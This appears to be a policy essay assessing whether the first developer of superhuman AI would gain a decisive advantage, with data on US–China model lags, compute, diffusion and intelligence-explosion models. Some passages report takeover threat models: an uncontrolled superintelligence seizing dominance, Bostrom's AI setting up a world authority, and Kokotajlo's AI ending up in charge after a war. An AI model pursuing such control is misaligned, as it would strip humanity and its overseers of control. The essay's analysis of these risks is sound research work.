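# Would the First Developer of Superhuman AI Gain a Decisive Advantage? How to Judge the Claim, with Great-Power Rivalry and Population Change Taken into Account

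## The claim and the steps it depends on

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches and then surpasses people at intellectual work. Many people in those companies and in governments believe that whoever succeeds first will keep most of the benefits, or even be able to dominate everyone else. Politicians and executives use this belief to argue for building faster and for treating AI as a contest between the United States and China. Judging the belief requires answering several questions about technology, economics and war, and some of the answers may support it while others weaken it.

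Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, clearly outperforms the best human experts in nearly every intellectual field. People often conflate the two in public debate. The *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises the American Congress, combines them by defining AGI as systems that at least equal people in every cognitive domain and would also surpass the sharpest human minds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes them. It describes AGI as performing most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, while superintelligence might be as far beyond people as people are beyond frogs. The distinction matters because a country could develop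 AGI first and still not be the first to develop superhuman AI.

A first-mover advantage is a temporary head start that comes from building or using a technology before others do. A decisive strategic advantage is far stronger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His definition, as quoted by Mateusz of the research group Convergence Analysis, requires a lead in technology and other respects large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The EA Forum reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough now. So a superhuman system that could be decisive against rivals who have nothing like it might not be decisive against rivals who are six months behind.

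### Money, national strength and domination

When people say that the first developer of superhuman AI will win, they may mean that it will earn most of the money, that its country will become the strongest in the world, or that it could dominate everyone. One of these can easily happen without the others. If a company earns most of the industry's profit by selling its system to customers in every country, its shareholders become rich, but foreign armies and laboratories have the same system as its own country. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on decisive advantage, pointed out more generally that all the copies of an AI together could be more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different parties control different copies. She added that new technologies usually turn out this way.

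Wealth can also be taken by force. In the discussion below Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought that others would be more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than to let it seize the world's resources without serious repercussions.

Being the strongest country does not amount to domination either. Mateusz points to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States was much more powerful than its opponents and still failed to secure the government it wanted. Those wars are imperfect evidence, since the United States chose to limit what it spent and destroyed. But any country that wants to dominate others without exceeding what its own citizens will accept faces a similar limit.

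### From Good to the White House

The oldest part of the idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because that includes designing machines, it could design a better machine, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI improves AI research, so that progress keeps speeding up. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it stays under control (Gizmodo reprints the full sentence). Good believed that human survival depended on building it early. His argument concerns humanity as a whole and does not depend on a contest between countries.

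Recent accounts of the mechanism include rough estimates of its speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI that can substitute for human researchers to compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months.

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom added rivals to the argument by asking whether one AI project will get far enough ahead of the others to dictate the future. The answer depends largely on the size of the gap between projects and on how fast AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In the historical examples that Grace takes from the chapter, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of their followers. A six-month lead means little if the transition takes ten years, but if it takes three months, the leader finishes before the follower begins. Bostrom argued that even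 a follower who starts before the leader finishes may end up far behind, because progress accelerates throughout the transition. He also listed outside influences on the gap, such as the spread of ideas and governments that regulate the winner or confiscate its gains.

Ten years later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued from this that the United States must win the race to superintelligence. His essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage", and that a lead of only months could be enough if the intelligence explosion is rapid. In an essay the same year, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies combine military superiority with an offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that support it. Mateusz mainly credits these two essays with making the argument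 prominent. Before 2024, people who spoke of an "AI race" often left it unclear whether they meant world domination or ordinary economic competition.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission turned the argument into official advice. The Washington Times (2024) reported that its top recommendation was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A commissioner told Axios (2025) that the United States being "the first mover" was critical. The Commission's case was weak on an important point. Mateusz reports the journalist Garrison Lovely's observation that the Commission cited no evidence for its claims that China's government intends to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

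The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and has announced that it is pursuing "global AI dominance". In September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He did not say whether the prize is money, national strength or domination. Rendall and colleagues, who collect these statements, see no obvious sign that China is talking or behaving, at least in public, as though it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they add that China may feel compelled to try if the story of a race takes hold.

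### Why many people expect leads to erode

The main sceptical view is that technology spreads. In a guest contribution to Grace's post, Christiano argued that new technologies normally spread through the whole world, or at most stay within one country or coalition during a war, and that a small group with a better technique still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. The technology's owners also have a reason to release it, because it is more useful when more people deploy it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, a jump he called conceivable but unlikely.

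That estimate depends heavily on the budget. By the same proportion, a project with $100 billion to spend would need only a hundredfold increase, so the argument weakens as AI projects grow. Christiano himself allowed for a different exception, in which a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% because AI research capacity abruptly turned out to matter far more than anyone had thought. He thought this was not too likely, and even less likely if people saw it coming.

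Theft also shortens leads, and believers and sceptics differ mainly on whether anyone can prevent it. Some of the critics whom Rendall and colleagues cite think that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Among the believers, Aschenbrenner warns in *Situational Awareness* that China could steal the key algorithms, or even the finished system, unless American laboratories tighten their security. Other sceptics argue that even a brilliant idea must go through procurement and production before it changes an economy or an army.

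### Who the first developer could be

The first developer could be a company, a state or, if nobody controls the system, the AI itself. Bostrom distinguished the people who work on a project from those who control it, and Grace takes this up in her notes. A company may build the entire system and still not decide how it is used. Bostrom thought that a government that foresaw an intelligence explosion might want to monitor the project or take it over, and that this would be much easier with a large project than with a small one that had hidden from the start.

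"The state" can mean very few people. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. Most Americans would then gain rather little from an American victory.

Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence that escapes human control might take the dominant position itself. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom went further, arguing that an AI with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a human group to use it to set up a single authority over the whole world. One reason is that human leaders may hold back from a gamble with even odds of supremacy and destruction, whereas an AI might be less cautious.

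### Five steps and their arithmetic

For the first developer of superhuman AI to dominate everyone else, five things must hold in turn. The developer must have a lead, and the lead must last or grow. The developer must turn it into economic or military power, and rivals must be unable to stop this. Finally, the developer must control the system, since otherwise the advantage belongs to the system itself.

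Others have divided the problem in similar ways. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) divides the question of superintelligence into six nested questions. Mateusz separates the possibility that some AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage from the further claims that American dominance would be good for the United States, that the country can achieve it soon enough to justify the cost, and that racing is its best policy even after rivals react. The claim that racing is the best policy does not follow from the five steps, because all five could hold and racing could still be a mistake if it raised the risk of war or of losing control.

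Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step has a 70% chance of holding, given that the steps before it have held.

| Step | How it could fail | Chance that everything so far holds |
|---|---|---|
| A lead exists | Several developers arrive almost together | 70% |
| The lead lasts or grows | Followers catch up through imitation, hiring or theft | 49% |
| It turns into economic or military power | Factories, laws and armies change too slowly | 34% |
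| Rivals cannot stop it | Rivals deter, sabotage or attack the leader | 24% |
| The holder controls the system | The AI pursues aims of its own | 17% |

The last figure is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. Someone who finds every step likely can therefore find the whole chain unlikely. The result depends heavily on the probability given to each step: 90% per step gives 59%, and 50% per step gives 3%. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, so the 17% only illustrates how the probabilities of five steps combine. Claims short of domination need fewer steps. A country can grow much stronger through AI even if its rivals can still stop it from dominating them.

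The calculation misleads if people estimate each step separately and then multiply, because nearly all the steps depend on the same unknown, the speed of an intelligence explosion. Suppose progress is equally likely to be explosive, which gives every step a 95% chance, or gradual, which gives every step a 45% chance. Each step still has a 70% chance on average, but the chance that all five hold is (0.95⁵ + 0.45⁵) ÷ 2, or about 40%, more than double the first answer. This is because each success is evidence that progress is explosive, so once a lead exists, the chance that it lasts rises from 70% to 79%.

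Dependence between the steps can also lower the claim's overall probability. A large and visible lead gives rivals a stronger reason to act while they still can. Rendall and colleagues think that states might risk nuclear war rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage, especially if the rival's leading AIs were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. In that case, success at the early steps makes it harder for the leader to overcome its rivals.

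A single chain also leaves out other routes to dominance. In the table, the chain reaches the last step 24% of the time and fails there in 30% of those cases, which leaves about a 7% chance that an uncontrolled AI dominates instead of its developer. A follower could also steal the leader's system, take fewer precautions and overtake it, as Aschenbrenner fears China might in *Situational Awareness*. And an AI could take control without winning an open fight against humanity. In the discussion below Grace's summary, Daniel Kokotajlo described an AI that advises one faction in a war between humans and is somehow in charge when the war ends. He was defending a comparison with Cortés and Pizarro, whose few hundred men overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires. Other participants replied that disease and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of that success. If so, a modest technological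 lead can have large effects when other conditions favour its holder, and a chain built around the lead alone leaves out those conditions.

Population matters to this question because it has long been a main source of national power, supplying a state's workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The great powers' populations are ageing, and some are already shrinking, in the same decades when superhuman AI may arrive. A state running short of workers has more to gain from machines that can do their work.

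## How far ahead the leading developer is

The simplest way to measure a lead is by how long ago the leader had a system as good as the follower's best. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On an index that combines many tests, GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which came out 3.4 months earlier. That gap is the lead on the day of GLM-5.2's release, when it is shortest. It grows daily until the follower releases something better.

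Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126 on the index in March 2023, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161 in April 2026. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself but takes other results from developers' reports, which it admits may be cherry-picked. Old scores also shift slightly as new results come in. Still, the index rests on far more evidence than any single test.

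A lag in months can mislead even when the scores are right. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes a backward measure, how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, from a forward one, how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. The best models whose trained parameters anyone can download have recently been about four months behind the leaders by the backward measure, and 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the followers need about seven months to gain 8 points. The two measures can differ because the best score rises in jumps, so just after a jump the followers are only a few months behind by the backward measure but still have many points to gain.

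### The lead between companies

GPT-4 held first place on Epoch's index for 352 days. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and from then until June 2026, 17 models held first place in turn, for a median of about seven weeks.

Epoch AI counts changes in the leading model, though, and the new leader often comes from the same company as the old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company stayed in front for 194 days. Epoch also counts any improvement, however small, as a change of leader. In its June 2026 scores, GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0, which is well within the margin of error.

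If superhuman AI arrived under these conditions, another American company would probably be weeks or a few months behind the first developer. The American lead over China is longer, but it doesn't belong to a single developer, and not all American companies share it. In the same scores, Meta's best model, at 154.6, was only slightly ahead of the best from China's Alibaba, at 153.2.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

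The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with the hardware can run it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it over the internet. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is now largely the same as the lag of Chinese models behind American ones.

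Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Applying the same rule to Epoch's scores from June 2026 gives a gap of about six months, since Alibaba's best model matched the best American models of early December 2025. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar figure with its own tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

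Governments have studied the gap most closely in cyberattacks. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave open-weight models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and also had them attack simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 about four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and nearly seven on the networks. The institute regards the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. Through most of 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

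AISI warns that its results cover only cyber capabilities and support no inferences about other abilities. It also does not claim that open-weight models will soon repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. This caution was reasonable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the newest measurements, which put open-weight models six to seven months behind on cyber tasks in October 2026 and about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

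| Who is behind whom | What the tests cover | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind American models, 2023–2025 | General ability | 7 months on average, range 4–14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed models, January–May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 behind American models, June 2026 | General ability | 6 months | CAISI |
| Open-weight behind closed models, mid-2026 | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months | AISI |
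| GLM-5.3 behind closed models, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

The trend in the lead is harder to judge than its size. Epoch's average lag for open-weight models was three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, while AISI saw the cyber gap narrow over roughly the same period. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, but that forecast depends on new restrictions continuing to work. A lead of about half a year fits most of the evidence.

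### What six months is worth

Researchers often describe AI systems by the length of task they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, a developer with a six-month lead is one and a half doublings ahead, and its system can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. When the follower's system can complete a four-hour task, the leader's can complete one of about eleven hours. If the doubling time is seven months, the factor is 1.8, and if it is three months, the factor is 4. Scores on Epoch's index rise by about 15 points a year, so a six-month lead is 7 to 8 points, a little less than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

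Neither number measures power. A system that can handle tasks 2.8 times as long does not produce 2.8 times as much income or military strength, and index points have no meaning outside the index. How much work a developer gets from a model also depends on how many copies the developer can run. On tasks that both the leader's and the follower's models can do, a follower with more chips could get more done than the leader, even with a weaker model.

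On other tasks, a small difference in ability can determine whether a model succeeds. One of AISI's simulated attacks takes 32 steps, and GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to step 11 before it stalled. An attack that stalls there is incomplete, however close the two models are on an index. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough. She writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that no one had a clear answer, and that American policy seems to assume a larger lead is always better.

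### Common errors

Most public comparisons use released models, so they miss part of the lead when a developer holds back its strongest model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations a preview of Mythos because it feared attackers would misuse the model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that these partners were using it to find and fix software flaws before the public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. A model can therefore matter a good deal before the public can use it. Chinese developers may hold models back too, so nobody outside the companies can be sure how large the gap is.

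Even released models differ from the versions that evaluators test. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. The public versions refuse some of those tasks.

A second error is to treat one benchmark as a measure of general ability. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence figure based only on LiveBench, where DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. On a broader index cited by Tom's Hardware, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American model 65, a gap of 28%. Neither percentage can be converted directly into a lead in months.

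Easy tests hide gaps between models, because no model can score above 100%. In CAISI's results, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on one set of school mathematics problems, slightly above Mythos Preview's 95.0%, which on its own would suggest that China had caught up. But when CAISI asked the models to rewrite programs in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. CAISI keeps that test private so that developers cannot train on it.

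Much the same happened with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article in Spanish, describes it as practically equal to Anthropic's most advanced model. In the magazine's own test, seven models built a website for a fictional coffee shop, and most got every function to work. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on harder tasks, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), including a benchmark on which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a complete attack. Its overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Both findings can be true, since building an ordinary website does not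 require the best model available.

This error, which AISI warned against, can also exaggerate a lead. Tom's Hardware describes a gap of six to seven months "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 and credits it to Epoch, but Epoch's published figure for GLM-5.3 is for cyber capabilities.

A country can lead in building AI models without leading in their use. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of AI systems, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenRouter is only part of the market, because people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly do not go through it. But large American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, have also adopted Chinese models, which cost less. Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*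 cites a Microsoft study of the second half of 2025 in which the United States ranked 24th by the share of people using generative AI, far behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore.

### What produces the lead

The largest American advantage is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. A developer with more compute can train larger models and try more ideas. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

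Developers need capital to pay for that compute. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China, according to Stanford University figures cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. These figures exclude spending by the Chinese state, which put an estimated $900 billion into AI, quantum technology and biotechnology combined over the past decade. It is unclear how much of that went to AI.

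Talent explains the lead less well. About 37% of the world's top AI researchers now work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. The Council warns that if the past decade's trend continues, top researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one by 2028. Qian stresses the movement of researchers to the United States. Of every 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. They have good reasons to stay, since Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments. The United States leads despite having the smaller share of top researchers, which suggests that compute and money have mattered more than the number of researchers.

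American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China to preserve the American advantage in compute. Chinese developers have partly got around them by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The American government recently tightened the rules on such rentals, and Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has delayed releases as a result. Chinese chips are still a poor substitute. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations per second, while Nvidia's Rubin can perform 50 quadrillion when running models. By that measure, it would take 25 of the Huawei chips to match one Rubin. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips, but Qian argues that the extra electricity cannot make up for the shortage of advanced chips and memory.

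Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence considers the controls less effective. He argues that Chinese companies have learned to get more out of their existing hardware and are developing alternatives. The measured lags support part of each view. China has stayed within about half a year of the leaders despite the restrictions, so the controls have not produced a large lead. But nobody can observe how close China would be without them. The United States also depends on China, because Nvidia needs critical minerals from there to make its chips.

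### What erodes it

Diffusion, the spread of a leader's knowledge to others, happens partly when researchers change employers. They know which ideas worked and which failed, and knowing what failed can spare a follower expensive experiments. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, both returned to China from the United States. Qian's figures suggest that such returns are exceptions, but a laboratory may need only a few people with the right knowledge.

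Publication spreads knowledge more widely. A research paper explains a method, while an open-weight release gives others the finished system itself. Users can remove the system's safeguards, and no one can recall it because copies continue to circulate.

Followers can also use distillation, which means sending a large number of questions to the leader's model and training their own to imitate the answers. This is much cheaper than discovering the same abilities from scratch. Many people in the industry believe that Chinese laboratories owe much of their progress to distillation, but several of those laboratories deny this. Leading developers now hide more of their models' reasoning, and Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026. Distillation requires access to the leader's model, so a developer can prevent it by keeping the model entirely to itself.

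The lead would shrink most abruptly if a rival stole the leading model's weights. The rival would then have the finished model without paying for the research or the training. It would still need chips to run the model, and the stolen files would not include everything the developer knows about building the next one. So theft might let a rival catch up, but only for a time.

### Whether secrecy could hold

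People who expect leads to stay short point out that American companies have kept their best models closed for years, yet followers have reached the same level within months. Employees leave, and products reveal what is possible. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) adds that recent open-weight models such as Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success. On this view, a leader would have to work very hard to keep a secret that thousands of people partly know.

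Daniel Kokotajlo argues that this will change once AI does most of the research. The number of people who know the important secrets would then fall towards zero, and a rival cannot place a human spy among AI researchers in a data centre. He also expects the leader's AI to make its computers much harder to break into. Any remaining leaks would matter less, because people would still need months to understand and copy what they obtained. If the leader were progressing at 100 times the normal pace, a six-month delay would equal 50 years of ordinary progress.

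The main objection is that the followers would have AI too. Copying is usually easier than inventing because the copier starts with a product or a demonstration. AI that speeds up research should therefore speed up imitation as well. Kokotajlo replies that a follower six months behind in an intelligence explosion would be copying with much weaker AI, and that whatever it copied would soon be out of date. His reply is convincing if progress is that fast. At today's pace, a six-month-old model is still useful for catching up.

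His argument also assumes that the leader can trust its own AI to keep secrets. One reason to doubt this is the recent incidents of unpredictable AI behaviour that, according to El Financiero, led Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to endorse some form of slowdown. Even with fewer spies, rivals can study the leader's best system and use it in their own research as long as the leader sells access to it. The leader can prevent this by keeping the system to itself, but then it gives up the income from sales.

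## Whether a lead in AI grows or shrinks

A developer that stays six months ahead of its rivals can still widen its lead in capability if progress speeds up as AI gets better, but those six months will matter less and less if progress slows.

### One lag under different kinds of growth

Suppose the follower is always six months behind the leader. If capability triples every year, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 (the square root of 3) every six months, so the leader is about 1.7 times as capable as the follower today, next year and in ten years. With exponential growth like this, a fixed lag means a fixed ratio. If growth is slower than exponential, the ratio shrinks. For example, a leader that starts from zero and adds one unit a year has 10 units after ten years to the follower's 9.5, an advantage of only about 5%.

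Growth can also speed up as capability rises, because better AI does more of the research. A simple equation for this is dA/dt = A², where A is capability, so doubling A quadruples the speed of improvement. Its solution is A = 1/(T − t), where t is the current time in years and T is the date at which A becomes infinite. A follower that lags by L years has capability 1/(T − t + L), so the leader is ahead by a factor of (T − t + L)/(T − t). With a lag of half a year, the numbers are as follows.

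| Time left until T | Leader's A | Follower's A | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 times |
| 1 year | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.5 times |
| Half a year | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2 times |
| A tenth of a year | 10.00 | 1.67 | 6 times |

In every row, the follower moves along the same curve as the leader, six months later, and has not yet begun its steep rise when the leader reaches T. So even in this model, the leader stays far ahead for only about six months unless it uses that time to hold the follower back.

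Capability becomes infinite at T because the equation turns every gain into faster research at once and has no term for anything that could run out, so T is not a forecast that AI will become infinitely capable. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that if each improvement needs some minimum time before it helps to produce the next, only a finite number of improvements fit in before any given date. Capability can then grow extremely fast but cannot reach infinity. Physical limits would stop growth from following the equation somewhere near the last row of the table. With a tenth of a year left, the leader would have to double its capability in 18 days and then again in nine, which a developer whose training runs last for months cannot do.

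The ratio between leader and follower can widen even if there is no date at which growth reaches infinity. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log(A), which grows faster than any exponential but always stays finite. With a six-month lag, the follower is at about 16 when the leader is at 100, and at about 270 when the leader is at 10,000, so the ratio grows from about 6 to about 37.

All these ratios depend on what A measures. Ord points out that the same progress in chess programs is roughly linear in rating points but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. "Six times as capable" therefore has no meaning unless the scale is specified. Economists who model AI research often use A for efficiency, so a leader six times ahead can run six times as many AI researchers on the same chips.

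### What speeds progress up or slows it down

In most fields, new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so each further improvement takes more research. AI that does research adds to the total research effort as it improves. Progress speeds up if that effort grows faster than the difficulty, and slows down otherwise.

AI research requires chips as well as thought, because developers test ideas by training trial models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other work that did not go directly into a product. If a million AI researchers had to share the same chips, many would spend their time waiting. Nobody knows how far extra thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this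 from changes in the prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

Better training methods may also need more computing power to deliver their full benefit. Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimate that better methods raised efficiency 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If that pattern holds, AI researchers confined to a fixed stock of chips would run out of useful improvements. A shortage of compute slows the leader, but it also protects a leader that owns most of the chips, because a follower could not make up the difference with better software. The American leaders also face local opposition to data centres, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

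Ord focuses on how long each pass through the loop takes, which he calls the generation time. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The fast loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. In an old model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the loop keeps getting shorter. Suppose AI does all the work of doubling computer speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The faster AI would finish the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months, and at this rate computer speed would become infinite after four years. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time of any real loop can shrink towards zero like this.

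How quickly findings spread limits how many months the follower can lag. If everything the leader learns reaches a well-equipped follower within six months, the follower cannot fall much more than six months behind, although the ratio between their capabilities can still grow, as in the table. If findings stop spreading, the two can start to grow at different rates. Suppose the leader's capability triples every year and the follower's only doubles. The ratio then grows by half each year, and the lag lengthens by more than four months a year, even though neither side's growth rate changes.

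Money can produce such a difference in growth rates, because a developer with a better model earns more and can buy more chips to help build the next one. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their theory but leave it out of their estimate, partly because they expect it to be slower than the loop through research.

### The software intelligence explosion

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI might improve explosively through better software alone. This is their reply to sceptics of an intelligence explosion, who often object that new chips and factories take years to build. They imagine a system that can do all the work of AI research. Soon after it arrives, developers could run far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. They guess that the time software takes to double in efficiency might fall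 from about six months to one or two.

They use a toy model to explain what happens next. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress fizzles out. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. If that pattern continues, each doubling takes 75% as long as the last, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Progress speeds up when each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows down when it takes more.

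Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Their figures also show how r would affect a lead. Suppose two developers own the same number of chips, the follower automates its research six months after the leader, and neither copies the other. If r = 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last. By the time the follower automates, the leader's software is about 14 times as good as the follower's. But the leader's progress is now slowing, while the follower is starting its own fast early doublings. Six months later the leader's software is only about three times as good, and after another year it is less than twice as good. With r = 3 and the same first doubling, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last,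 and the leader reaches the limits of software in less than three months, before the follower has automated its research.

If AI progress fizzles, the leader can still have a very large advantage, but only for months. Progress has to keep accelerating for the advantage to grow until it reaches a physical limit.

Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a program at a given level of accuracy fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1. They see two large obstacles, the fixed number of chips for experiments and the months it takes to train each new system, and argue that better algorithms could shorten both experiments and training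 runs. Their evidence is weaker for a world with fixed hardware, because it comes from years when researchers also had rapidly growing amounts of compute, and some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from the chips.

A different reservation, from Ord, is that in most recent models of this type the AI becomes cheaper to run but no cleverer, so the amount of labour explodes but intelligence does not. He regards this as a minimum, since AI researchers could also work on making AI cleverer. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) extends the analysis to the size of the first speed-up and the distance to the limits of software. That distance matters to rivals because, if the leader soon reaches those limits, a follower six months behind reaches them six months later.

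### Objections to explosive growth

Rendall and colleagues count *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, among the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad argues that supporters of the hypothesis assume extraordinary growth without giving extraordinary evidence. His example is Bostrom's model, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad notes that fast growth often levels off. A well-known 1960 model of world population, fitted to accelerating growth, implied an infinite number of people by 2026.

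His main evidence is that ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971.

However, the chip figures also show why the growing difficulty of finding ideas doesn't settle the question. In those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Output therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort, far above the threshold for accelerating progress in Eth and Davidson's model. If faster chips had themselves done the research, progress would have accelerated despite the fall in productivity.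 But they didn't, and every step required people, money and factories. Thorstad's evidence is therefore strong against anyone who ignores diminishing returns, but weaker against Eth and Davidson, who build them into r.

A lead also doesn't require the kind of growth Thorstad rejects, in which AI improves at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The leader needs only to be well ahead of its nearest rival for long enough to act, and the fizzle described above can keep it that far ahead for several months.

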